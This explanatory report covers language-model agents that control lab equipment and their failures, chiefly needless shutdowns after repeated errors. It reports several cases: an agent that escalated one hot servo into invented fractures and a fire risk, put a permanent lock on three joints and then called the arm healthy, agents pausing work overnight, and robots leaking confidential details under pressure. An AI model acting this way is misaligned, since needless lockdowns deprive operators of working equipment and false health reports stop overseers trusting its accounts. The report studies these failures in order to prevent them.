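# How language-model agents fail when they control machinery, including needless shutdowns after repeated errors

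## How a language model operates a machine through software

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and usually images, and produces text. To make one run a heater, a microscope or a robot arm, engineers connect it to ordinary software that turns some of its output into commands and feeds the results back to it. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, reading results and choosing the next action through software tools. Agents now control real equipment, and some of their failures have no close parallel in older control programs. There is limited direct evidence on one such failure, in which an agent treats a repeated error message as a serious breakdown and disables a machine that could have kept running.

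A well-documented current example is the Accelerator Assistant, an agent that staff address in plain English at the Advanced Light Source in California. The facility is a synchrotron, a ring in which circulating electrons give off X-rays for experiments stationed around it. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked the agent to move each undulator (a magnet array with an adjustable gap) from its widest recent gap to its narrowest and back, measuring the size of the electron beam along the way. The agent found the readings and settings it needed among the control system's more than 230,000 process variables, drew up a plan, wrote Python scripts and ran them. Preparation took minutes instead of the hours a specialist would have needed. The laboratory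 requires an operator to approve everything the agent writes to the controls.

Other accelerators, fusion facilities and observatories are adopting the same underlying framework, according to the Accelerator Technology & Applied Physics Division's *Agentic AI Enables Advanced Light Source Experiments*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names about a dozen laboratories and manufacturers in its announcement of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for connecting agents to devices. One of them, the quantum-computer firm QuEra, had an agent develop a controller that brings a drifting laser back to its set frequency 99.3% of the time without human help.

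### From a sensor reading to a heater

For example, a heating block may need to hold samples at 37 °C. A thermometer in the block produces a small voltage, which the block's controller, a circuit board with its own fixed program, converts to a number such as 34.1. A driver on the laboratory computer then fetches the number. The driver is software that translates between the computer and the device, and its commands either read a value ("get temperature") or write one ("set temperature").

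The reading then goes to the harness, an ordinary program that sends the model text, executes its tool calls and controls when it runs. The harness adds the reading to the context, which is all the text and images available to the model when it chooses its next action. A reading or warning that is missing from the context can't affect that choice.

A model's context has limited room, so harnesses discard some material. The harness in *SOLVE* (2026), a robot-arm system, keeps the images from the latest two observations and replaces older ones with placeholders. Longer runs often replace the full record with a rolling summary, a short account of earlier steps that the agent rewrites as it goes. But *Is this machine playing?* (2026) found that automatic summarising was not enough to keep coding agents going. After a few hours, the agents grew less active and often fell into idle loops. It helped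 to restart the session every hour and warn the agents five minutes beforehand to update the memory files.

With 34.1 in its context, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that software turns into a command or a reading. Here it might call `set_temperature` with the value 37. The harness may check the call before passing it on. In *SOLVE*, the model must make exactly one tool call per turn, and the harness returns invalid calls with an explanation.

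Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A program called an MCP server lists the tools it offers and the arguments each one accepts. Any harness that follows the standard can call those tools and receive results in a common format.

Beyond the MCP server, the command travels through much the same software that human operators use. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, where an MCP server hands each request to a queue program. That program works through a layer of device software and then through EPICS, a control system common at such facilities, which drives the motor. Much smaller devices need a shorter route. *Device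 Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) describes a bridge program on the host computer that checks the call and packs it into a message of a few dozen bytes, which a cheap microcontroller can handle. For the heating block, the driver sends the new setting, the controller lets current into the heating element, and the next reading shows whether the block is warming.

Some protection should sit below the software that the agent works through. An interlock is a fixed mechanism, independent of the agent, that blocks or stops a dangerous action no matter who ordered it. One example is a thermal fuse that cuts the heater's power at 60 °C. A watchdog is a simple, separate program or circuit that acts when the main controller stops responding or leaves set limits. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control platform, on trial at the Advanced Light Source, that keeps the agent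 entirely outside the safety system. Device controllers and separate safety hardware reject unsafe commands, whether they come from a model or a person.

### How an error message comes back

When a reading fails, the driver turns the failure into a line of text, the MCP server wraps the text in a result, and the harness adds the result to the context. Detail can be lost at every step. The Model Context Protocol developer page *Errors* distinguishes a tool error, which arrives inside an otherwise successful reply for the model to read, from a protocol error, which never reaches the model. An agent may therefore receive no report of some faults, and for others receive only a sentence that a programmer wrote long before the fault occurred.

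The fault itself can lie in four quite different places. The messages below are invented, but ordinary:

| Location of the fault | State of the heating block | What the model might read |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Heating normally; the request got lost on the way | `read_temperature failed: timed out` |
| Driver | Heating normally; the driver has lost its connection | `read_temperature failed: no response` |
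| Sensor | Unknown; the thermometer cable has come loose | `read_temperature failed: no valid response` |
| Machine | Cold; the controller has burned out | `read_temperature failed: device not responding` |

Only the last row describes a broken heater. The loose cable may be the most dangerous of the four, because a controller that wrongly registers "cold" will keep heating, but a reader could not tell this from the four messages.

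The server that Du and colleagues describe includes an "ok" flag in every result and, when a call fails, an error field that explains why. Calls fail in this same format whether the queue program is unreachable, nobody has opened a control session, or a device name is misspelled. The queue program also rejects any write while a scan is in progress, so an agent's write can be rejected even when the machine is working normally.

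Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, provoked 21 harmless failures on ten MCP servers. The machine-readable fields marked 18 of the 21 as failures and gave the specific cause of none. A reader could work out the cause of 19 from the free text. No result indicated whether it was safe to send the same request again. Most of the failures were calls to tools that did not exist or calls with the wrong type of argument, and none were timeouts or hardware faults, so the audit is only indirect evidence about machinery. It does show how much a model depends on the programmer to word the message carefully, since it has to guess when the message is only "no response".

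Agents can misjudge where a fault lies. Anthropic reports that when protein samples foamed and caused errors at the drug company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to see that the problem was physical and not a software bug. People evaluating agents can make a similar mistake. *Alpha* (2026) tested model-driven robot arms by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing errors or false readings to see how a system responds. One batch of 99 attempts produced no usable results: 70 ended in network or similar runtime errors, 26 ran into a usage quota, and 3 stopped before the first step. In a separate matched set of 60 episodes, the language model and a faultless conventional planner failed on the same episodes when the actuator slipped or the arm could not make the movement. Without the planner for comparison, evaluators would have blamed the model for those failures.

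Errors also differ in how long they last. A passing error appears once, and the next call works. A repeated error comes back each time the agent tries, perhaps because the cause remains or because the agent keeps sending the same bad request. A latched error stays until someone resets it, even if the cause has gone. Suppose the block's overheating alarm latches at two o'clock and the block cools within ten minutes. At five o'clock the controller will still return the alarm, and an agent that checks every minute will have collected about 180 copies of it from one event.

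A persistent error is an error message that keeps returning, whether or not the underlying condition is serious or still present. The term covers both repeated and latched errors because an agent often can't tell them apart from the text alone. A new reading from another sensor, or the time the alarm first went off, would usually be enough to distinguish them.

### The main failures and their outward signs

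A language model can choose the wrong action because it misreads a sensor value. In April 2025 Hackaday's *Comparing 'AI' For Basic Plant Care With Human Brown Thumbs* described a hobby project called PlantMom. Its builder connected Google's Gemma 3 model to light, temperature and soil-moisture sensors, a grow light and a water pump, and asked it to keep a chili plant alive. The model confused wet and dry soil readings and left the soil saturated. An onlooker would see this failure as an action that suits the opposite reading, such as running the pump when the moisture reading already indicates wet soil. One hobby project with a 2025 model is weak evidence of how often current models make this mistake, but the risk is general because a raw sensor number doesn't include a unit or indicate whether higher means wetter or drier.

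Units cause the same trouble. In Yang's example, a model is asked to raise the temperature to 72 and passes that number unchanged to a device that expects Celsius. In Yang's tests, however, which covered 675 tool calls from five models, the models corrected most of the obvious numerical mistakes themselves. Agents can also misread names. Pandolfi and colleagues describe an agent that matched a scientist's name for one motor axis to the wrong device without flagging any doubt, a mistake the scientist caught.

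An agent may also report an action that never ran. Signs of this are that the device's log has no matching entry, or that the reading the action should have changed stays the same. Sometimes the error comes from the server rather than the model. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes cases in which the server returned a success reply although the tool had failed, and in 3 of Mehan's 21 failures only the text showed that anything was wrong. Du and colleagues warn that a command may also have run even if the request went unanswered, so an agent that simply tries again may dispense a liquid twice.

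When a model departs from its instructions, the log contains commands that nobody asked for or that the written instructions ruled out. Du and colleagues argue on engineering grounds that a prompt can describe a limit but can't enforce it, since the model may misinterpret or misapply it. PlantMom's model kept the grow light on when it should have been off, which may have been a departure from instructions or another misreading.

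If an agent continues after a stop order, its movements or new tool calls have later timestamps than the order. This can happen even when the model is not defying the order. Long operations often run in the background, and a request to cancel one is not known to have worked until the equipment confirms it. An agent can therefore request the stop correctly and report "stopped" while the motor is still turning.

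When an agent hides a fault, the status is "healthy", but some readings are missing, or an alarm stopped just after the agent changed a limit or switched off the part that raised it. "Hiding" here doesn't imply intent.

The last group of errors concerns stopping equipment. In a needless stop, the agent shuts down or disables equipment whose true state did not require it. The sign is an idle machine whose independent readings are all within limits. In *Octopus Protocol*, Simeon, Wei and Fan (2026) describe an agent that disabled three joints of a robot arm and then reported the arm healthy. In a missed stop, the agent fails to stop equipment whose true state did require it, and the machine keeps running while its readings are out of bounds. Tests can easily overlook needless stops. *Words to World* (2026), a benchmark whose models include GPT-6 and Opus-5, sorts the handling of physical anomalies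 into successful recovery, detection without recovery, and failure to detect, with no separate category for shutdowns when there was no fault.

*JARVIS* (2026), by contrast, describes an agent that builds and tests circuit boards. During one run, the control for placing the circuit on the board stopped responding. The agent checked the circuit's actual position, found it within 0.2 mm of the target, accepted the placement and continued. It looked for a second reading before deciding what the error meant, as the heating-block example requires. This was a single run, and a person stood at the emergency stop throughout.

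### Why switching off can do harm

A needless stop is sometimes harmless, as when an agent parks a camera rail, but it can also cause damage. A machine's safe state is the condition in which it does the least harm, and that does not always mean switched off. An arm without brakes drops what it is holding when it loses power, and a cooling pump protects whatever it cools only while it runs. If an agent turns off a heating block at night because of a false alarm, every sample in it may be spoiled by morning.

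Large shared machines can be slow to restart. Hellert and colleagues write that any interruption of the beam at the Advanced Light Source typically causes at least 30 minutes of downtime, and possibly several hours, and affects dozens of experiments on more than 40 beamlines. An agent that shut off the beam because of a lost network connection would therefore do more harm than the lost connection itself.

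Stopping the machine can also remove the evidence needed to correct the mistake. A joint without power may no longer report its load, and switching off a heater makes it impossible to see whether it would have held its temperature. The error that prompted the stop may then stay latched on the screen, with no new readings to check it against.

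## Recorded cases of agents shutting equipment down after repeated errors

The clearest published case is the robot arm with three disabled joints, where the agent started from a real fault signal but ended with a shutdown that its readings did not support. Other cases are partly similar, but in most of them the agent only wrote alarming text or waited, and in one it made the opposite mistake and kept going. None of the cases comes from an experiment designed to measure how often agents stop machines needlessly.

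### Eleven hours with a robot arm

Simeon and colleagues built Octopus to save people from writing driver software by hand. A coding agent identifies the devices attached to a computer, writes tools to control them and puts the tools on an MCP server. A background program (daemon) then runs the agent at regular intervals. Each time, the agent reads the log of tool calls, the current camera picture and its own rolling summary, and fills in a health report. If the report includes a problem, the daemon has the agent attempt a repair.

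The repair instructions cover missing software packages, broken tools, corrupted files, dead servers and devices that have moved to another port, but not overheating motors. For problems the instructions don't cover, the health report has a "failed" status and a "fatal" severity that should bring in a person, but this time the system was running unattended.

The arm was an SO-ARM101, a publicly documented model. The researchers also gave the agent a written description, which mentioned that one motor on their arm was already disabled in hardware and that joint 2 had a resting rule to keep it from overheating. The agent's instructions therefore treated heat as a hazard before the elbow got hot. The paper doesn't discuss whether that influenced what followed.

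The run lasted 11 hours and 17 minutes, with a check every 300 seconds and 24 repair episodes in all.

| Period | Length | Repair episodes | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 4 h 05 min | 0 | The agent finds nothing to repair |
| Missing log | about 52 min | 5 | The agent infers that the server keeps crashing |
| Quiet again | 2 h 17 min | 0 | The repaired server stays healthy |
| Hot elbow | 2 h 36 min | 19 | The agent limits the arm more and more tightly |
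| After the lock | 1 h 27 min | 0 | The agent reports the arm healthy |

(The paper gives no length for the five log repairs; 52 minutes is what the other periods leave over.)

The first problem was a gap in the log. The server was logging to a file that the agent's monitoring instructions did not cover, so the agent saw no error message, only missing entries. It concluded that the server was repeatedly crashing silently, and the fifth repair worked. The conclusion was a risky guess, since a healthy server that logs to the wrong place leaves the same gap, but Simeon and colleagues count it as correct and rate it as harder than reacting to an error message.

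The servo in the arm's elbow, a motor with its own position control, then gave a temperature warning. The servo really was hot, and the agent's first action was correct. Over the 19 episodes, the agent wrote a complete heat policy for the arm. It capped the motor's torque (twisting force), retuned how hard the servo corrected position errors, and enforced a duty cycle, which limits the share of time the motor may run.

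Each time the agent woke after that, it inherited its previous conclusions through the rolling summary and tightened the limits further, never loosening one. A new repair episode began about every eight minutes. As the restrictions grew, so did the agent's diagnosis, from one hot joint to sheared gears and tiny fractures in the structure. The agent finally declared a `FIRE_RISK` status, under which it zeroed three joints and set a permanent lock.

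For the remaining 87 minutes the agent reported the arm healthy, because it had disabled every joint that could report a fault.

### Which parts of the diagnosis were real

The arm's electronics report only position, load, voltage and temperature, and a camera filmed the arm throughout, so the agent's conclusions are fairly easy to sort.

| Agent's conclusion | Readings that bear on it | Assessment |
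|---|---|---|
| The elbow servo is hot | Temperature | Real |
| Gears have sheared | Position and load, at best indirectly | No supporting signal |
| The structure has tiny fractures | None, unless a crack were visible to the camera | Invented |
| The arm is a fire risk | Temperature and the camera picture | The heat was real; the camera backed up none of the rest |
| The arm is healthy | None from the disabled joints | Unknown |

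The paper mentions no inspection of the gears afterwards, so the claim of damage is unsupported but not disproved. This makes little difference to judging the agent, because even if the elbow did have a worn gear, the agent could not have known that from those four readings.

Resting the elbow was defensible, because the paper reports a heat signal from that joint. It reports no other heat signal, so the agent shut off at least two of the three joints without a reported one. The permanent lock is even harder to defend, because a motor that has cooled down can usually work again.

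Simeon and colleagues call the escalation their sharpest limitation and attribute it to the way the agent's memory works. They propose letting direct readings override the agent's notes, requiring the agent to cite a reading for every claim, letting old claims expire, and having a person confirm any irreversible declaration. They implemented none of these changes, so the run doesn't show whether they would have helped. They also say the outcome was benign only because the agent happened to drift towards caution, since a similar drift towards reassurance could have left a failing machine running.

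They also credit the agent with writing, in the same episode, a heat policy that no software library for the arm supplies. That seems fair for the early steps, but an operator would still have found the arm disabled in the morning.

Most of the system's other repairs went well. Simeon and colleagues count 33 repair episodes across all their deployments. Of these, 14 fell into categories that the written instructions covered, and those 14 ended with working software. In one, every camera tool raised the same error after a faulty package installation. The agent noticed within 13 seconds, named the three affected tools, suspected a conflict between two versions of the package and reinstalled the right one. The next camera call succeeded 58 seconds after the agent noticed the error.

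In another deployment the agent had left the camera out when it built the tools. It later classed the problem as a device that had moved, which was wrong, but the prescribed response was to search for the hardware again, and that restored the camera after 355 seconds. So a wrong diagnosis need not do harm. In both of these repairs a working camera could settle the matter. No reading could have told the agent that its imagined fractures had healed, so once it believed in them it had no obvious point at which to stop tightening. (That last step is an engineering argument; the researchers did not test it.)

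### Reports from users of the Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic opened the Model Hardware Standard to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026, and several of them have described both failures and successes. The announcement and the accounts below include an agent that misread a persistent error and another that halted its own work, but none that disabled a device because an error kept returning.

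The misreading happened at Genentech, in the episode with the foaming protein samples. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' case studies, Claude was tuning the speed at which a robot draws up liquids. Thick solutions form bubbles, which distort the volume drawn and interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface. When the bubble error appeared, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and produced more bubbles. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, also reports that Claude's first response made more foam.

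After the researchers explained the cause and told Claude to move to a clean well and mix less, it followed those instructions for the rest of the run. In the same project, Claude recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect fluid.

Genentech's case is nearly the reverse of the Octopus run. The error kept recurring and the physical situation was getting worse because of the agent's own retries, so the repetition was a useful warning. An agent that had learned to ignore repeated error messages would have done even more damage. The Octopus agent took a continuing problem as proof that it was spreading. An agent can't tell these two situations apart by counting repeated errors.

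A camera seems to have helped in a similar situation at Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory-automation company. It showed bubbles in a tube, so the agent did not have to guess from an error code whether the problem was physical, and it proposed spinning the sample in a centrifuge. Unlike Anthropic's version, the blog post *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that the system messaged a human operator, who carried the plate to the centrifuge and back.

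noze reports that at QuEra, Claude often stopped to ask for human confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky. Nobody was there to answer at night, so some experiments stayed paused until morning. QuEra's team said it preferred an overly cautious agent to an insufficiently cautious one, which is reasonable when the agent controls about $0.7 million of precision equipment. The pauses left equipment idle, as a needless shutdown would. They were not quite needless stops in the sense used here, though, because the agent disabled nothing and would have resumed after a single reply. No error triggered them either.

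QuEra's own article, *Holding the Light* (2026), doesn't mention those pauses, but it gives more detail on the laser controller that Claude developed. The 99.3% success rate corresponds to 695 recoveries in 700 trials, with 100 trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance. The finished controller is an ordinary program with fixed logic and doesn't run a language model. The figure is therefore good evidence about the program but very little evidence about how an agent would behave with live control of the laser.

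After a disturbance, the laser can settle at a wrong frequency where it looks stable, so the controller declares success only if one signal confirms that the laser is stable and a separate measurement confirms the wavelength. It did not claim success in any of the five failed trials. The Octopus agent had no such requirement, and it wrongly called the arm "healthy" because it took silence from disabled joints as a good sign.

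Claude also worked on tuning the laser, this time with the agent itself in the loop. noze reports that one session ran 363 experiments over 16 unattended hours, longer than the whole Octopus run, and neither noze nor QuEra mentions any escalating alarm. According to QuEra, every candidate setting that made the laser lose its frequency was detected and reversed, so a bad result did not leave the equipment more restricted for the next attempt, as each episode with the arm had. This difference may not explain why the session went smoothly, since the two projects also differed in their equipment, their models' tasks and the amount of expert review.

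Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University deliberately created six faults in a setup with a liquid handler, a plate reader and a robot arm. They removed a plate, rotated a plate, kept the reader busy, disconnected a camera, made a device unreachable and activated the emergency stop. The system blocked all six operations before anything moved. noze credits the limits enforced by the driver, so the model may have contributed little. If the faults are treated as interchangeable trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 54%.

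The test also could not detect needless shutdowns. Refusing to start was a sensible response to each of the six faults, so an agent that stopped at every error would have received full marks. For example, a busy reader calls for a short wait, but permanently disabling it would have blocked the movement just as effectively.

The same team let its agent make one costly decision alone. The first experiment gave a poor curve, with a statistical fit (R²) below 0.9, because the highest concentration was too strong for the plate reader. The agent discarded the plate and repeated the experiment at half the top concentration, which gave a good curve. The agent could justify discarding the plate by the low R² and check that decision against the new measurement.

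An agent can also leave the decision to stop to a person. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a reaction that copies DNA through cycles of heating and cooling. Anthropic says the agent halts the procedure at the right moment, but according to the blog post, it first asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher says yes, the agent ends the reaction and holds the sample at 4 °C, a safe state in which the instrument stays on.

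Some equipment makers offer the standard as a way to avoid needless halts. Automata (2026), a laboratory-automation company, says that when someone had left a plate or tube in the wrong slot, its platform asked Claude to diagnose the problem and propose a recovery, and the platform then assessed the proposal. This is a vendor's demonstration with no published failure rates.

### A robot that could not reach its charger

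An older case, well known for text much stranger than anything in the Octopus paper, comes from *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). *Butter-Bench* put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The model's tools were simple actions, such as driving a set distance, taking a photo or returning to the charging dock.

The benchmark has six tasks built around delivering butter in an office. A model must find packages, pick the one likely to hold butter, notice that a user has left their desk, wait until someone confirms taking the butter, plan a route in short segments, and carry out a full delivery. Each model attempted every task five times. Three people controlled the same robot through a web page, with the same tools as the models and no prior knowledge of the building.

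| Operator | Average completion rate |
|---|---|
| People | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% |

Each model had 30 attempts, and only one separates first place from second. The models are also at least a year old, so the ranking is out of date. The scores don't measure how a model reacts to faults. The famous incident happened while the researchers were still developing the setup, and it was not one of the scored tasks.

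Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling a robot with a low battery and a malfunctioning charging dock, and the harness kept sending it the same instruction to dock. The model responded sensibly at first, reporting a timeout and a battery level of 19% and suggesting that someone check whether the dock was visible. After the second failure, it also recommended checking for obstacles and making sure the dock had power.

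By the twenty-first round, the model was reporting corrupted memory and total system failure. Later rounds contained notes from a therapy session for the robot and, at the twenty-fifth, a musical about docking. At both the second and twenty-fifth attempts, the model quoted 19% charge, 14.11 volts and a current of −0.91 amps, although a battery under load should drain. Sharrock and colleagues don't say why the readings stayed the same, but the attempts may have followed one another very quickly, or the model may have been copying old numbers without taking new readings.

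As with the elbow servo, the initial problem was real: the dock was broken and the robot needed help. The claim of corrupted memory had no more support than the claim of fractures in the arm, and anyone who read only the later messages would have looked for the wrong fault. Unlike the arm's agent, the docking agent called for a restart in its text but disabled nothing, as far as the published account shows. The case is evidence that a model's language can escalate while the error stays the same. It is unknown whether the agent would have acted if the robot had offered a tool for shutting itself down.

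Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the outburst in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but produced nothing close to the earlier monologue. The researchers then deliberately put models under pressure with a low battery and a supposedly broken charger, and offered repairs in exchange for confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of an open laptop, possibly without understanding that the screen was confidential. GPT-5 withheld the picture but revealed the laptop's location. Those trials tested whether models keep secrets under stress, so they don't show whether newer models would stop a machine needlessly.

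During testing, a model also drove closer to some stairs to take a photo for a warning to the researchers, misjudged the movement and went over the edge. Checking a reading again is valuable, but an agent controlling a moving machine may have to take a risk to do it.

### Refunds that nobody answered

Andon Labs, which developed the robot, also encountered the same inflated language when no machine had failed. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven real vending machines in company offices. The project was a follow-up to Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' test of whether a model can manage a vending business coherently over a long period. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and staff did the physical work.

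In one deployment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 acted as chief executive over two other agents. Customers were asking for refunds, but the staff who processed them by hand had not replied for a while. After a little over 30 minutes, the agent was writing about a payment "apocalypse", a permanently blocked system and the destruction of the business. It also created many notes and tasks in the same style, most of them practically meaningless.

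The refunds were blocked, but nothing supported the word "permanently", and a single message from a staff member would have resolved the crisis. Andon Labs writes that in extreme cases the perceived urgency stops agents from using their tools efficiently. Operators should probably worry more about that effect than the wording, because an agent busy filing emergency notes may not check the one reading that would show the situation is less serious. The company saw the urgent language grow over time and found it strongest in messages between agents. The report doesn't describe any agent shutting down a vending machine during the episode.

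These two cases are not fully independent. The same company ran both with models from the same family, and the robot's harness extended the one used for Vending-Bench and the vending machines, so a quirk of that harness could have contributed to both. A different group did the Octopus run with different software, which makes the resemblance a little more persuasive.

### Signs in the logs, and the missing rate

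Someone reading the Octopus log could have spotted the problem before the agent declared a fire risk. The clearest sign is a diagnosis of something no sensor measures. The arm had no way to detect fractures, the docking robot's battery readings gave no information about its memory, and an unanswered message can't establish that a payment system is permanently blocked. In all three cases the agent started with a true observation and added a cause or consequence it had not observed.

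A second sign is rising severity with no change in the readings. This is clear for the docking robot but less certain for the arm, because Simeon and colleagues don't publish a series of temperatures and the elbow may have grown hotter during some of the 19 episodes. If it did, part of the tightening was justified, though not the broken gears.

Other signs appear only where an agent can change the equipment. Limits that move in one direction for hours are worth checking, particularly if the agent never records what reading would let it relax them. A return to "healthy" right after the agent disables a part is also worth checking. The QuEra pauses showed neither of these signs. An operator would have noticed the pauses from a question that had gone unanswered since the evening.

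The published cases don't show how often these failures happen. Of the 24 Octopus episodes, 19 belong to the escalation, and each of those inherited the conclusions of the one before, so for this purpose they amount to one observation. One escalation in one long run is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 2.5% and 100% of such runs (95% interval), and even that range assumes the run was typical. Simeon and colleagues chose not to inject faults and recorded whatever arose, which is how they came across a failure they say they would not have thought to provoke. This approach also left them without a detection rate or a count of comparable overheating incidents that an agent handled well.

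It is also unclear which model controlled the arm. Simeon and colleagues say they used a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash for their quantitative runs, but they class the arm as a case study and don't separately name its model. Without a second run on the same arm, using another model or another form of memory, nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the model and how much from the way the system fed the model's notes back to it.

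Published cases are probably biased in both directions. Papers report unusual failures, such as a robot writing a musical about its charger, but leave out thousands of uneventful nights. Needless shutdowns can also be mistaken for ordinary breakdowns. A technician who finds an idle machine with a plausible note about a damaged gear may reset it, see that it works and not investigate further.

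## Why a repeated error is read as growing danger

The robot-arm run doesn't show whether the model or its memory caused the agent to treat a hot elbow as a fire risk. Researchers have tested several possible causes separately, but nearly always with text puzzles, arithmetic or office software. Six explanations are worth considering, and more than one may apply to the arm.

| Proposed cause | Kind of evidence | Evidence from equipment |
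|---|---|---|
| The model counts repeated messages as new evidence | Controlled experiments with written reports | None |
| Earlier mistakes in the context lead to more | Controlled experiments with arithmetic, quizzes and tool calls | None on shutdowns |
| A summary keeps a conclusion and loses its basis | Controlled experiments on memory | One robot-arm run, with no comparison run |
| Irrelevant or alarming text misleads the model | Failure analysis for irrelevant text; nothing on tone alone | None |
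| The model doesn't know what is normal for the machine | Engineering argument | Motor measurements, but no test of an agent |
| Training favours caution or visible action | Conjecture | None |

### Repeated messages counted as new evidence

Suppose a heating block has a serious fault 1% of the time. An error message appears in 90% of checks when there is a fault and in 10% when there isn't. Out of 1,000 checks, 10 will involve a faulty block, and 9 of those will produce the message. The other 990 will involve a healthy block, and 99 of those will also produce it. The chance of a fault after one message is therefore 9 in 108, or 8.3%.

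Each further message multiplies the odds that the block is faulty by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), provided it is a separate observation. But if one stuck flag in the controller produces all the messages, the later ones would follow the first whether or not the block was faulty, so they don't change the odds.

| Messages so far | Chance of a fault if each is independent | Chance if all come from one stuck flag |
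|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 45% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 88% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 8.3% |

Many real messages fall somewhere between the two columns. When errors follow a normal distribution, *k* messages with correlation ρ carry as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites this old result. The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no messages. Five messages with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.3 independent ones, which puts the chance of a fault at about 60%, while a correlation of 0.6 reduces these figures to about 1.5 and 20%.

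Repetition can also provide some information. If most false alarms come from glitches that clear within seconds, a message that lasts an hour is unlikely to come from a glitch. But it could still come from either a real fault or a stuck flag, since both would last.

Shao and colleagues tested whether models make this mistake. In each puzzle, they gave a model six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Every report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt described exactly how much reports from the same source depended on one another, so a short program could calculate the correct answer to all 2,976 puzzles. In the most extreme setting, a source's three reports were always identical and should have counted as one.

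Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning switched off, gave those three reports the weight of about 2.9 independent ones. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse, at 3.4 and 5.5, which is more weight than even three independent reports should get. Haiku's weighting would put the chance of a fault at about 86% after three copies of the heating-block message. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both using a little reasoning, were almost exactly right throughout. GPT-6 Luna, without reasoning, mostly stayed too close to the starting probability, so cheap models do not always overestimate the danger.

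Telling the models to count each source only once removed nearly all of Haiku's error when the reports were copies, but it made Opus 5.5 and Sol worse when the reports were independent, because they discarded good evidence. Genentech's foaming samples present the same difficulty, since the repeated error there really was a sign of growing trouble.

The good results also depended on the prompt. When given exact figures for dependence, Opus 5.5 and Sol both matched the fully informed answer on all 998 puzzles. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues replaced those figures with a verbal description, and Opus 5.5 matched the answer on only 319 puzzles and Sol on 435. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since the models no longer had the numbers. An ordinary error log is even less helpful because it usually doesn't describe how its messages depend on one another.

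Models can also give the same text more weight when software splits it into several records. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, presented the same 160 words from one document either as a single record or as four. Splitting the text raised the models' preference for the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. The four models tested were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A harness that adds a new line to the log every minute during one fault similarly splits a single event into many records.

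Liu and colleagues also prove that no program can always recover the right grouping from text alone if different groupings could have produced the same text. For example, five lines of "device not responding" could be five failed measurements or five readings of one flag. Even correct information about the source may not be enough. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to several publications from one clinical trial, although they could recognise the connection when asked separately.

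However, there is some evidence that models discount repetition to some degree. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran more than ten million trials with twelve models and found that successive pieces of evidence moved the models by less than the sum of their separate effects. None of these experiments involved a machine or gave the model a way to switch something off.

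### Earlier mistakes in the context

A model tends to continue the pattern in its context. If that pattern includes mistakes, the model may make more of them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

In one experiment, models had to keep a running total. The prompt listed five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to the total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If a model were 99% accurate on every turn, its chance of having made no mistakes would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

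To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, or made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still somewhat below its starting level, so a long history alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers grew. Larger model size reduced the harm from length but not from errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after an error-free history but still got worse after one with errors.

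By contrast, Qwen3 reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may weaken the tendency to continue the text. They also noticed that the reasoning models didn't refer back to their previous answers.

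That second explanation is less reassuring for someone running a machine. The running-total puzzle lets a model start afresh at each turn, but an agent has to look back to know which limits it changed and why. Immunity in the puzzle may therefore not carry over to a job where the model must read its old conclusions.

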